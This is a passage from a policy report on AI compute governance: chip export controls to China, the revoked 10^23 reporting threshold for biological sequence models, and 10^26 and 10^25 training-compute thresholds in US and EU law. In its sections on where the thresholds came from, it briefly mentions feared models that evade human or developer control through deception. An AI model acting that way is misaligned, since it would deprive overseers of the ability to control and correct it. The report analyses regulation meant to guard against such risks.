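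That is one of the few public measurements of the computing behind an AI system that Chinese forces may use, and both sides can cite it. Nvidia had also made the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule, so American hardware contributed to the model. Stricter limits would have made the work more expensive, but perhaps not impossible. An H800 has the same TPP as an H200, so matching the cluster's peak speed would take about 13,700 H20s, or more if the larger number of chips worked together less efficiently.

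Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. DeepSeek-V3 needs roughly 700 gigabytes of memory, and a server with eight H20s has 768. Because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, a military unit can use one without owning a cluster. The 1995 survey found a similar gap in computing needs between developing a submarine sensor and using it.

Purchase records show that Chinese military organisations wanted American chips, though often in small numbers. *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022) identified 97 AI chips in public military purchase records from 2020, nearly all designed by American companies. Reuters reported in January 2024 that the Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the 28 organisations under tighter restrictions, had bought six Nvidia A100s in May 2023 to train an AI model. These records are evidence of preference more than need,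 since a buyer may choose Nvidia because its software is familiar. They also omit secret purchases.

Supporters of the controls can reply that military orders matter less than they once did. If civilian companies train the models and the armed forces then use them, most of the relevant computing will never appear in a military contract. This is a good reason to look at China's total chip supply, but it also makes the military's needs almost impossible to separate from those of the whole Chinese AI industry.

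The controls are therefore likely to affect the training of new, very large models most. They can do little about small recognition systems or models that anyone can already download. How much a delay in training harms China's forces depends on how much better the next model is at military work, which neither Huang nor the bureau tried to estimate.

### From the diffusion rule to the H200

The Biden administration extended chip controls to most of the world with the diffusion rule, issued in its last week in January 2025. The rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The United States and 18 close partners had the easiest access. JD Supra reports that for some transactions within that group, exporters had to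 send the government a certificate before shipping chips with a combined TPP above 253 million. About 16,000 H200 chips would reach that threshold.

Most other countries were to have a national allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 such chips. The rule limited the total computing power a country could buy, which a limit on the speed of a single machine cannot do. It also controlled some AI models according to their training compute.

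Exporters were to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, but days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Earlier requirements remained in force. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that in May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters that since 2023 they have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country.

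Policy on the H20 changed twice within months. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the chip now needed an export licence. Nvidia told investors that the reason was the risk that buyers would put the chips into a Chinese supercomputer. The H20 is poorly suited to nuclear simulation because it performs only about one trillion 64-bit operations a second, so a 100-petaflops machine would need 100,000 H20s. At 32-bit precision, about 4,500 would reach the 200-petaflops limit.

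In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20 after all, and in August it agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that he wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. In making this case, he did not mention what the Chinese military could do with the chip.

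In December 2025 President Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200's total processing performance is about 6.7 times that of the H20, close to the factor of six given in *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presented the change as strengthening national security.

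The resulting rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. Officials consider applications case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. This time the bureau named the chips it meant the rule to cover, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Introl calculates a TPP of 20,800 for the MI325X, so the new limit is only 1 per cent above it.

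The other conditions mostly protect American customers. A company's shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States, and they must not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and military buyers remain excluded. The bureau wanted to ensure that China's computing capability did not exceed America's. In JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler gives another reason, that the sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

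Sullivan and Kessler both wanted the United States to stay ahead. Sullivan sought to do this by denying China the best chips, while Kessler expected the income and influence from selling them to help American companies. Neither argument determines how much computing is dangerous in Chinese hands. If American customers buy a million H200s, the 2026 rule allows sales of up to 500,000 to China, enough for more than 240 clusters of the size that trained DeepSeek-V3.

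### Remote access and smuggling

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing time from a data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged this gap in the chip controls in 2023 and asked for advice on closing it. On 15 November 2026 it announced a rule to stop buyers from getting round them this way, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

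Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule also restored earlier licence requirements for many countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass chips on. In *No Red Flags* (2026), Nanos, Patel and Sherman expect more legislation from Congress and name two bills, RASA and MATCH.

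Smuggling weakens all of these limits. The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang about it on 3 December 2026. The next day, Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total had ended up in China. If each chip accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips. A military institute that wants six, as Harbin did, would have little trouble finding them among so many.

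## The 2023 reporting threshold for biological AI models

Chip export rules limit hardware regardless of its intended use. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, instead set reporting thresholds for the computing used to train AI models. Developers had to report to the government if they used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train a model mainly on biological sequence data. For other models the threshold was 10^26, a thousand times higher. The order is the clearest recent attempt to give one dangerous field a separate computing threshold, but the government published no reason for choosing 10^23.

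### Models that read proteins and DNA

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, and DNA is a chain built from four bases. Biologists write both as strings of letters, so computers can process them much like text. A biological sequence model is an AI model that learns patterns from very large collections of these strings. Scientists use such models to predict the shape a protein folds into, design new proteins and find the stretches of DNA that control genes, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the computing used for AI models.

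Many of these models have the same internal design as chatbots. Those trained on protein sequences are called protein language models, and researchers can adapt each one to many tasks. Other models, such as AlphaFold, do a single job. Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as the top specialised models.

A common estimate of the training compute of a language model is

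*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, the small pieces of data it learns from. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and four more to work out how the parameter should change. The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B has 100 billion parameters and learned from 1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10^23 operations.

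A run of 10^23 operations would take 100 Nvidia A100 chips about three months at 40 per cent of their peak speed. A company or a well-funded university could manage that.

### A number without a published reason

The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require developers to report their current and planned training, how they protected the model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour. These included the results of any tests of whether the model made it easier for non-state groups to obtain biological weapons.

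Both thresholds applied only until Commerce defined its own technical conditions, which it was supposed to update regularly. The section that contains the thresholds gives no reason for either figure and does not name any ability that a biological model gains at 10^23 operations.

In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). It would have put the general threshold into regulations but left biological models to "a separate survey". The proposal did not include a date for that survey or a reason for the figure of 10^23. It is unclear whether the department ever sent out the survey.

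No explanation for the threshold has been published, so the reason for it is a guess. The drafters may simply have picked a round number above what most developers had used. Epoch estimated that the leading biological models of the time took 10^22 operations or more to train, and 10^23 was the next power of ten. Officials had similarly based the 1988 supercomputer limit and the 2022 chip limits on existing machines.

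The order was also unclear about which biological models it covered. The reporting duty was for "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as having at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. Most biological models are much smaller and narrower. But the interim threshold applied to "any model" trained with more than 10^23 operations, so a developer with a narrow model of 5 billion parameters above that threshold could have argued that the duty applied or that it didn't.

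### Which models were near the threshold

Epoch's first analysis, from early 2024, covered nearly a hundred biological sequence models. One, xTrimoPGLM-100B, was clearly above the threshold, at 6 × 10^23 operations. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

The model above the threshold came from Tsinghua University and BioMap, a Chinese biotechnology company, so an American reporting rule would probably not have applied to its developers. The order therefore seems to have covered no known American biological model when Biden signed it.

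The American company EvolutionaryScale announced its protein model ESM3 in June 2024 and put its training compute at about 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold. Evo 2, a DNA model that the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. By the formula above, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or 22 times the threshold.

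The exact number of models that have passed 10^23 operations since then is unknown. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024 but has compute estimates for only a small subset. Those estimates range from 10^17 to 10^24 operations.

Growth in training compute for biological models also appears to have slowed. The first analysis found that it had risen eight- to tenfold a year over six years, although the estimate left out the smallest 20 to 40 per cent of training runs in each year. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov) used a larger set of more than 360 models and found rapid growth from 2017 to 2021, then a notable slowdown. The largest runs are consistent with that slowdown. Evo 2 took less than four times as much computing as xTrimoPGLM-100B, described 19 months earlier, whereas eightfold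 annual growth would have produced about a 27-fold increase.

The slowdown would have kept the 10^23 threshold useful for longer than the computer limits of the 1990s, which ordinary machines exceeded within a year or two. It would also have kept the number of reports small.

### The word "primarily"

A developer could avoid the biological threshold by mixing biological data with text. Epoch estimated that public databases hold about 7 billion distinct protein sequences, or 1.4 trillion tokens at roughly 200 amino acids each. A general model that takes 10^25 operations to train typically learns from about 10 trillion tokens, so its training data could include all of these sequences and still be mostly text. The model would then be below the general threshold of 10^26 operations and need no report, despite using a hundred times the computing that triggers reporting for a purely biological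 model.

Galactica-120B, a scientific language model from 2022, took more than 10^23 operations to train and learned partly from protein databases. Biological data made up a minority of its training material, so Epoch concluded that the biological threshold probably did not apply to it.

Another gap is tools for designing small molecules such as drugs, one of the two largest categories in Epoch's later survey. Many of these tools learn from chemical databases, and a model trained mainly on chemical data would not have met the biological condition at any size.

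### Whether more computing means more danger

A computing threshold makes sense only if models above it are more likely to be dangerous than models below it. The best evidence for this in biology is that protein language models have improved as developers made them larger. Epoch reports that xTrimoPGLM-100B outperformed Meta's smaller ESM2-15B on most benchmark tasks. But the two models also differed in design and training data, and the benchmarks measured ordinary scientific work, not the ability to cause harm.

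Other evidence suggests that data matter more than computing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper that generally defends such thresholds, says it is unclear whether they suit biology at all. It notes that researchers have not established how the performance of specialised biological tools rises with computing, and that data quality matters much more for these tools than for general models. Epoch's later survey likewise concludes that progress depends more on the supply and quality of data than on computing, and that computing may be even less relevant to abilities that could be misused.

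A model's training compute is a poor guide to what data it was trained on. For example, viruses account for only about 2 per cent of the entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database. A developer who removed all of these entries from the training data would reduce the training compute by roughly 2 per cent, or not at all if other data replaced them. The threshold would treat the model the same way with or without the viral data.

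The developers of Evo 2 and of the openly released version of ESM3 deliberately left certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens out of the training data. Evo 2 is one of the largest biological models by training compute, but the omission limited what it could learn about some of the organisms that worry governments most. A much smaller model trained on data from those organisms could be of greater concern.

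This protection is weak when anyone can download the weights, because another developer can train the model further on the missing data, which Epoch warns can recover the lost ability. Such retraining usually takes far less computing than the original training, and developers often do it for legitimate purposes. In the later survey, 253 of the 1,196 models are adaptations of an existing one, and 58 of those build on the ESM-2 family, whose largest model was below the threshold.

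Direct tests of dangerous abilities could show whether danger rises with training compute, but few developers run them. Only 2.3 per cent of the models in the survey, or about 27, have a reported test of this kind. General-purpose chatbot models account for 68 per cent of those, which leaves about nine biology models. These are too few, and were tested in too many different ways, to establish a relationship.

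The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience instead rated tools by what they can do. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of 57 tools were rated "Red", for high concern, and another 15 "Amber", for individual follow-up. The other 29 raised no such concern, although they were also state of the art. A computing threshold could separate the Red tools from the rest only if they took the most computing to train.

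*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) calculates that RoseTTAFold, a popular program for predicting protein structures, took at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations to train. The reporting threshold was about 270 times higher. RoseTTAFold's developers used eight chips for four weeks, which would have cost about $10,000 in 2023. The program is not necessarily dangerous, but it shows that a small laboratory can afford to train a leading tool with far less computing than the threshold.

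### Narrow tools and general assistants

General chatbots and specialised biological tools create different risks. A Federation of American Scientists workshop summary (2026) reports concern that general models give more people, including malicious ones, the knowledge to attempt something harmful. Specialised tools may extend what experts can achieve. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* makes the same distinction and warns that rules designed for chatbots, such as reporting requirements for models trained with very large amounts of compute, may do little to reduce the risks from specialised tools.

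This is a good argument for treating biology separately and for setting a threshold below 10^26, but it does not support 10^23 in particular. It also does not justify a single threshold for all biological models, since some only classify or check data. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) largely leaves out such tools and focuses on those that help to design or modify biological material.

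The distinction between general and specialised models is also becoming less clear, because general models can now act as agents that plan a task and run specialised tools. People with less training can then use software that previously required an expert. The risk comes from using the two models together, so neither one's training compute measures it.

According to Epoch's later survey, 95 per cent of leading general models have some documented safeguard against biological misuse, compared with 1.4 per cent of the other models. Epoch did not assess how well these safeguards work.

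### The case for a low threshold as a trigger

Most of these objections apply to treating the 10^23 threshold as a measure of danger. The order used it only to decide who had to report, and did not forbid anyone from training or releasing a model. A developer of a harmless model would have spent some time on paperwork, and officials would have learned about the largest training runs in a field they knew little about.

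Training compute is a practical measure for a reporting threshold because, as *Training Compute Thresholds* points out, developers usually know it before training starts and outsiders can check it, whereas a model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists. The paper recommends using compute as a first filter and then examining the models above the threshold more closely, rather than using compute alone to decide which models need safeguards.

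If every developer above the threshold of 10^23 operations had described its safety tests, officials might also have begun to learn from the reports whether larger biological models were more dangerous. But the order asked for the results of tests that companies had carried out, and very few developers of biological models carry out any.

A first filter still has to catch most of the models that matter. To include RoseTTAFold, the government would have had to lower the threshold to below 3.7 × 10^20 operations, which a few chips can perform in a month. Universities produce most of the publicly documented biological models, so hundreds of academic groups might then have had to report. Any threshold low enough to catch work that needs so little computing will cover nearly everyone in the field. The Stanford researchers met the same difficulty in 1995 with military work that could run on ordinary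 workstations.

The threshold of 10^23 operations was a defensible way to monitor a handful of unusually large projects, but a poor way to find the most worrying biological tools. Officials would probably have learned more by asking whether a model had been trained on data from dangerous pathogens.

### After the revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the order's entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, now lists it as defunct. The Commerce Department had not finished its reporting rule, so the biological threshold never became a permanent regulation.

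The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule also used training compute, but to control exports of model weights, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. As of December 2026, there is no clear public record of any jurisdiction adopting a comparable threshold for biological models.

Some recent proposals focus on data instead. An expert quoted in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) suggests tiered access, which would let legitimate scientists, but not the general public, use the biological datasets most open to misuse. This would restrict the input that seems to matter most, but it could slow research and would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

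## Training-compute thresholds for general-purpose AI

When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, its general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations lapsed along with the lower one for biology. But California and New York have put the same 10^26 threshold into law, and members of Congress have used it in several bills. The European Union uses 10^25, a tenth as much. These rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and software agents. Lawmakers hope the threshold will identify the models most likely to have dangerous capabilities, meaning those that could enable severe harm, such as by giving substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

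### How much computing 10^26 operations is

The estimate for biological models, six operations per parameter per token, also works for general ones. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

That is almost four times the European threshold and well under half the American one. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the calculation. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold.

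A regulator can check such an estimate against the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 running at peak speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. The newer H200 is about three times as fast. H200s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would need roughly 70 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations, or nearly five months on 20,000 chips. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, this would cost $140 million.

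Agreeing on which computing to count is harder. After the main run, called pre-training, developers improve a model by fine-tuning it on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. California's statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, counts all these stages toward the total. The preamble to the EU AI Act also counts the computing used to produce artificial training data.

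Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the computing used for pre-training. In 2024 fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to that amount, and other companies often fine-tuned the same model again, so measuring it each time seemed impractical. That advice is now outdated because developers put far more computing into reinforcement learning. A developer that counts only pre-training could report a total below the threshold for a model that is above it.

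### What the thresholds trigger

| Law or bill | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect against theft | In force |
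| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety information and report critical incidents; the largest developers must also publish a safety framework | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Follow a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit; the very largest developers also need an outside assessment | Revised since, not law |

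None of these thresholds forbids anyone from training a model. The European one creates a presumption that a model above it poses "systemic risk", which the developer can try to rebut. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds.

American lawmakers have tended to add conditions about money. New York's bill, as the State Senate first published it, required the computing to cost more than $100 million. The enacted version follows California's law more closely and reserves the main duties for companies with large revenues. Illinois also has such a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets two tiers based on revenue and spending. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over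 three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills under discussion in early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to check developers and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use.

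*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act without giving a computing threshold. But the bill would let a federal testing centre limit how fast a developer's models improve or the "inputs" to the models' development. Computing is the most obvious input to limit, so the bill could lead to a cap on computing, whereas the existing laws only require companies to report and take precautions.

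### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* quotes the revoked order's definition of the models that worried its drafters, which covers those that could help non-experts make or use weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful automated cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The order does not connect any of these abilities to its threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The threshold was about five times higher, so it would have applied to the next generation of models and to few or none of those already on the market.

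The European threshold is closer to the compute used to train the leading models of its time. Under the AI Act, systemic risk depends on whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In late 2023, the European Commission explained that the 10^25 threshold captured GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and acknowledged that nobody yet understood the capabilities of models above it well enough. The threshold therefore indicates a model's rank among its contemporaries, but a model at the frontier in 2023 can be ordinary three years later and still exceed it.

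California's lawmakers explained their threshold of 10^26 operations partly by cost. An analysis by the California Legislature describes companies above it as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, which fits the rough estimate of $140 million for a single run. An earlier bill, SB 1047, combined the same threshold with a cost above $100 million and would have let a new state agency change the computing figure starting in 2027, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold at 10^26 operations.

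SB 53 names the harms it is meant to prevent, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement, and models that evade their developers' control. But the law does not explain why a model would become capable of any of these at 10^26 operations.

Researchers who want an international treaty disagree even more widely about where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify computing limits. One would ban training above 10^24 operations, one above 10^25, and two above 10^27. The strictest would also start regulating at 10^22. The thousandfold gap between the bans is partly due to differences in how much risk the researchers will accept. But the proposals would probably be closer together if anyone had measured how much training computation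 it takes for a particular danger to appear.

### The argument for a first filter

Heim and Koessler concede that training compute is a crude proxy for risk, but they use scaling laws to argue that it can serve as a first filter. Scaling laws are measured relationships between how much compute a developer uses to train a model and how well the model predicts data such as text. Models that predict better also tend to perform better on other tasks, including harmful ones. More capable models also attract more users, so a failure would harm more people.

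A developer who wants to stay below the threshold has to train with less computing, which usually produces a weaker model. This makes the limit harder to evade than a limit on the number of parameters, which a developer could meet by training a smaller model on more data. The threshold also spares most universities and small companies, because they cannot afford enough computing to reach it. The owner of a data centre can report how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the model.

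Like the biological threshold, a general threshold can apply before a model exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the risk of theft as another reason to act that early, since a government can then require security measures while the model is still in training.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the main case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) and that thresholds written into law were likely to fail.

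One of Hooker's examples was Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023. Within a year, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed it with less than a twentieth as many parameters. Llama was trained on more data, but by the usual formula its training still took only about a fifth as many operations, roughly 7 × 10^23 compared with Falcon's 3.8 × 10^24. Hooker preferred thresholds that change as the field advances, combined with other measures of risk.

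Heim and Koessler replied that she had misunderstood the purpose of the thresholds and misdescribed some of the laws that contained them. Their reply answers the complaint that a large model may be harmless, because its developer would have to do some testing and paperwork that would show this. It is a weaker answer to the example of Falcon and Llama, because the thresholds give nobody a reason to examine a small, dangerous model that falls below them.

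The two sides disagree partly because they are making different comparisons. Among models built at about the same time with similar methods, the one with more training compute is usually more capable. Hooker's examples compare models from different years. A statutory threshold has to work across years, so her objection becomes stronger the longer a legislature leaves the threshold unchanged.

### What later work adds

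*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after his veto, took a middle position. It advised against using training compute alone and suggested that, if lawmakers used it at all, it might work best as a cheap initial screen. It noted that training compute does not reflect how developers distribute a model or how many people adopt it. The report also stated a preference against relying on the size of the developer, but SB 53 combines developer size with training compute.

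*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast that a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations would cover 165 models by the end of 2028, and a threshold of 10^26 would cover 81, with the number growing faster each year. A regulator could individually study the handful of models that the European rule first covered, but would struggle to do so for 165.

A fixed threshold can become too strict and too lenient at the same time. Routine models pass it as companies buy more chips, while better methods give models below it abilities that only the largest models once had. Heim and Koessler accept that it is not obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold, since better algorithms are a reason to lower it and evidence that models above it are safe is a reason to raise it.

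The July text of the FRONTIER Act tells officials to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when they review the threshold, but lets them only raise it. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations turned out to offer serious help with a biological weapon, they could not lower the threshold to include similar models. A 2025 federal bill would have let the energy secretary propose a new definition, subject to Congress's approval, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. California chose a slower but more open procedure. From 2027, the state's technology department will advise lawmakers on how to redefine the law's scope, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

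Carnegie Endowment (2025) objects to regulating models at all and expects rules based on a model's characteristics to go out of date quickly. Companies increasingly combine several models with other software, and what the combined system can do depends partly on that software and on the computing available when it runs. The same objection would apply to a threshold based on parameters or test scores if a regulator examined only the model without the other software.

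### Better algorithms

The 1995 Stanford study for CISAC assumed that the computing needed for a fixed problem would fall as methods improved, but it had no measured rate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) later studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months.

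Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden signed the order. If the requirement halved every eight months, it would have fallen by a factor of about 27 by December 2026, 38 months later. That would put it at 3.7 × 10^24 operations, below both the European and American thresholds. At the slow end of the range it would be 1.5 × 10^25, and at the fast end about 5 × 10^23.

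These figures assume that a trend measured in text prediction also holds for other abilities, which nobody has measured in the same way. Some improvements help mainly at large scale, so a small developer may gain less than the average. But even at the slow rate, the compute needed to train the model would fall below 10^26 within months. The FRONTIER Act would require a review of its thresholds at least once every two years, and under the central estimate, the compute requirement would fall to an eighth in two years.

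Cheaper hardware adds to the effect. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that progress in hardware and software together will erode many controls by reducing the cost of a given capability. The formula for how long a 1990s computer control could last gives a rough idea of the speed. Take a laboratory that can afford 10^24 operations and wants a capability that now needs 10^26, a hundred times as much. If its money buys twice the computing every two years, and better methods halve the requirement every eight months, it gets there in

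log₂(100) ÷ (1/2 + 3/2) ≈ 3.3 years.

If the laboratory could use only 10^23 operations, it would need five years. A tenfold difference in compute therefore gives the leading developers, and the governments that supervise them, less than two extra years.

### Distillation from larger models

Distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a large one, also lets a developer avoid much of the expense when someone else has already paid to train the large model. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions and worked solutions, which a Google model had written. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The result outperformed o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from a few months earlier, on some sets of competition mathematics problems.

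Running sixteen chips for 26 minutes takes about seven chip-hours, or at most 2.5 × 10^19 operations. The open base model, Qwen2.5-32B, was trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. The additional training increased this by less than 0.001 per cent, leaving the total at about a third of the European threshold. Mathematics is an easy subject for this technique because the answers are easy to check. The base model also already had most of the necessary knowledge, so the experiment does not show that a thousand examples could train a small model to design a pathogen.

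New York's original bill covered any model that a developer had distilled from a frontier model, however little computing this took. This rule is a sensible way to catch models like s1, but it is hard to enforce. A regulator would need to know which model generated the training data, and developers can mix data from many sources or collect it from the internet.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Pistillo and Villalobos, describes distillation as one of several ways to obtain a powerful model without crossing a training-compute threshold. Others include reusing parts of existing models and enlarging a smaller model instead of training a large one from scratch. A law covers more of these methods if it counts the compute used to train the reused parts toward the new developer's total.

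### Computing at the time of use

The total also leaves out the computing that a model uses when it answers questions. A model often does better, without further training, when it works on a problem for longer or tries it many times and picks the best answer. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7 per cent of a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. With 172 times as much computing per puzzle, it solved 87.5 per cent.

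This extra computing is much less than training takes. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from the largest Llama 3.1 takes about 8 × 10^14 operations. A user could spend 10,000 times as much on one important question and still use less than a four-millionth of the computing that trained the model. Someone who could never train such a model can therefore still have enough computing to push it well beyond its normal performance.

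Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the upper end, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the European threshold and a twentieth of the American one, could perform like one trained with 10^26.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that using more computing when a model is run, rather than when it is trained, threatens regulation by training compute. It also notes that the gains from this extra computing eventually level off until researchers find ways to extend them, so a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual computing might waste most of it. One suggested fix is to also cover some systems below the 10^26 threshold, down to a lower one. Adding the computing at the time of use to the training total would be awkward, because the same model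 would then fall above or below the threshold depending on what each user did with it.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing legal regimes and finds that all of them attach duties to training a model and none to using it. It still describes training-compute thresholds as a useful way to screen new models. But the thresholds cannot control a model after training, and a model whose weights are public can stay in use for years while others find better ways to run it.

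### How soon other developers catch up

DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough check on these estimates. DeepSeek released it in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4, and reported results comparable to those of the best closed models, which by then were better than the original GPT-4. Training it took about a sixth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. This implies that the computing needed halved about every eight months, close to the rate that Ho and colleagues found. Some of the gain may have come from distillation, since OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on its models' output, but it isn't possible to tell how much from the published figures.

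DeepSeek also published the weights, so anyone could download them. Controls on access to a capability become much less effective once an open model has it, so regulators have only as long as the best open model takes to match the best closed one. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models had been about three months behind on average. That estimate uses a combined score from many benchmarks, and a particular dangerous skill could spread faster or more slowly. Even if the true gap were a year, the FRONTIER Act's officials might review their threshold only after open models had caught up.

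A short delay can still be useful. It can give software companies time to repair the flaws a new model discovers before criminals get similar abilities, and give governments time to decide which precautions they want. The 1990s controls also served more to delay than to prevent. Unlike today's, that delay depended on how many computers a manufacturer had sold, which officials could at least try to count.

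### Thresholds based on tested capabilities

An alternative to compute thresholds is to regulate a model by what it can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) names three company policies that take this approach: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each describes capability levels at which the company must strengthen its security or restrict how people use the model.

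American laws now combine these policies with a computing threshold. The July text of the FRONTIER Act uses 10^26 operations and the spending tiers to determine which developers must have a framework. Each developer then identifies its own capability thresholds and assesses its models against them. This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend, which is to use computing to determine who must test and the test results to determine which precautions are needed. The bill largely leaves companies to define what counts as dangerous, although it would require outside auditors.

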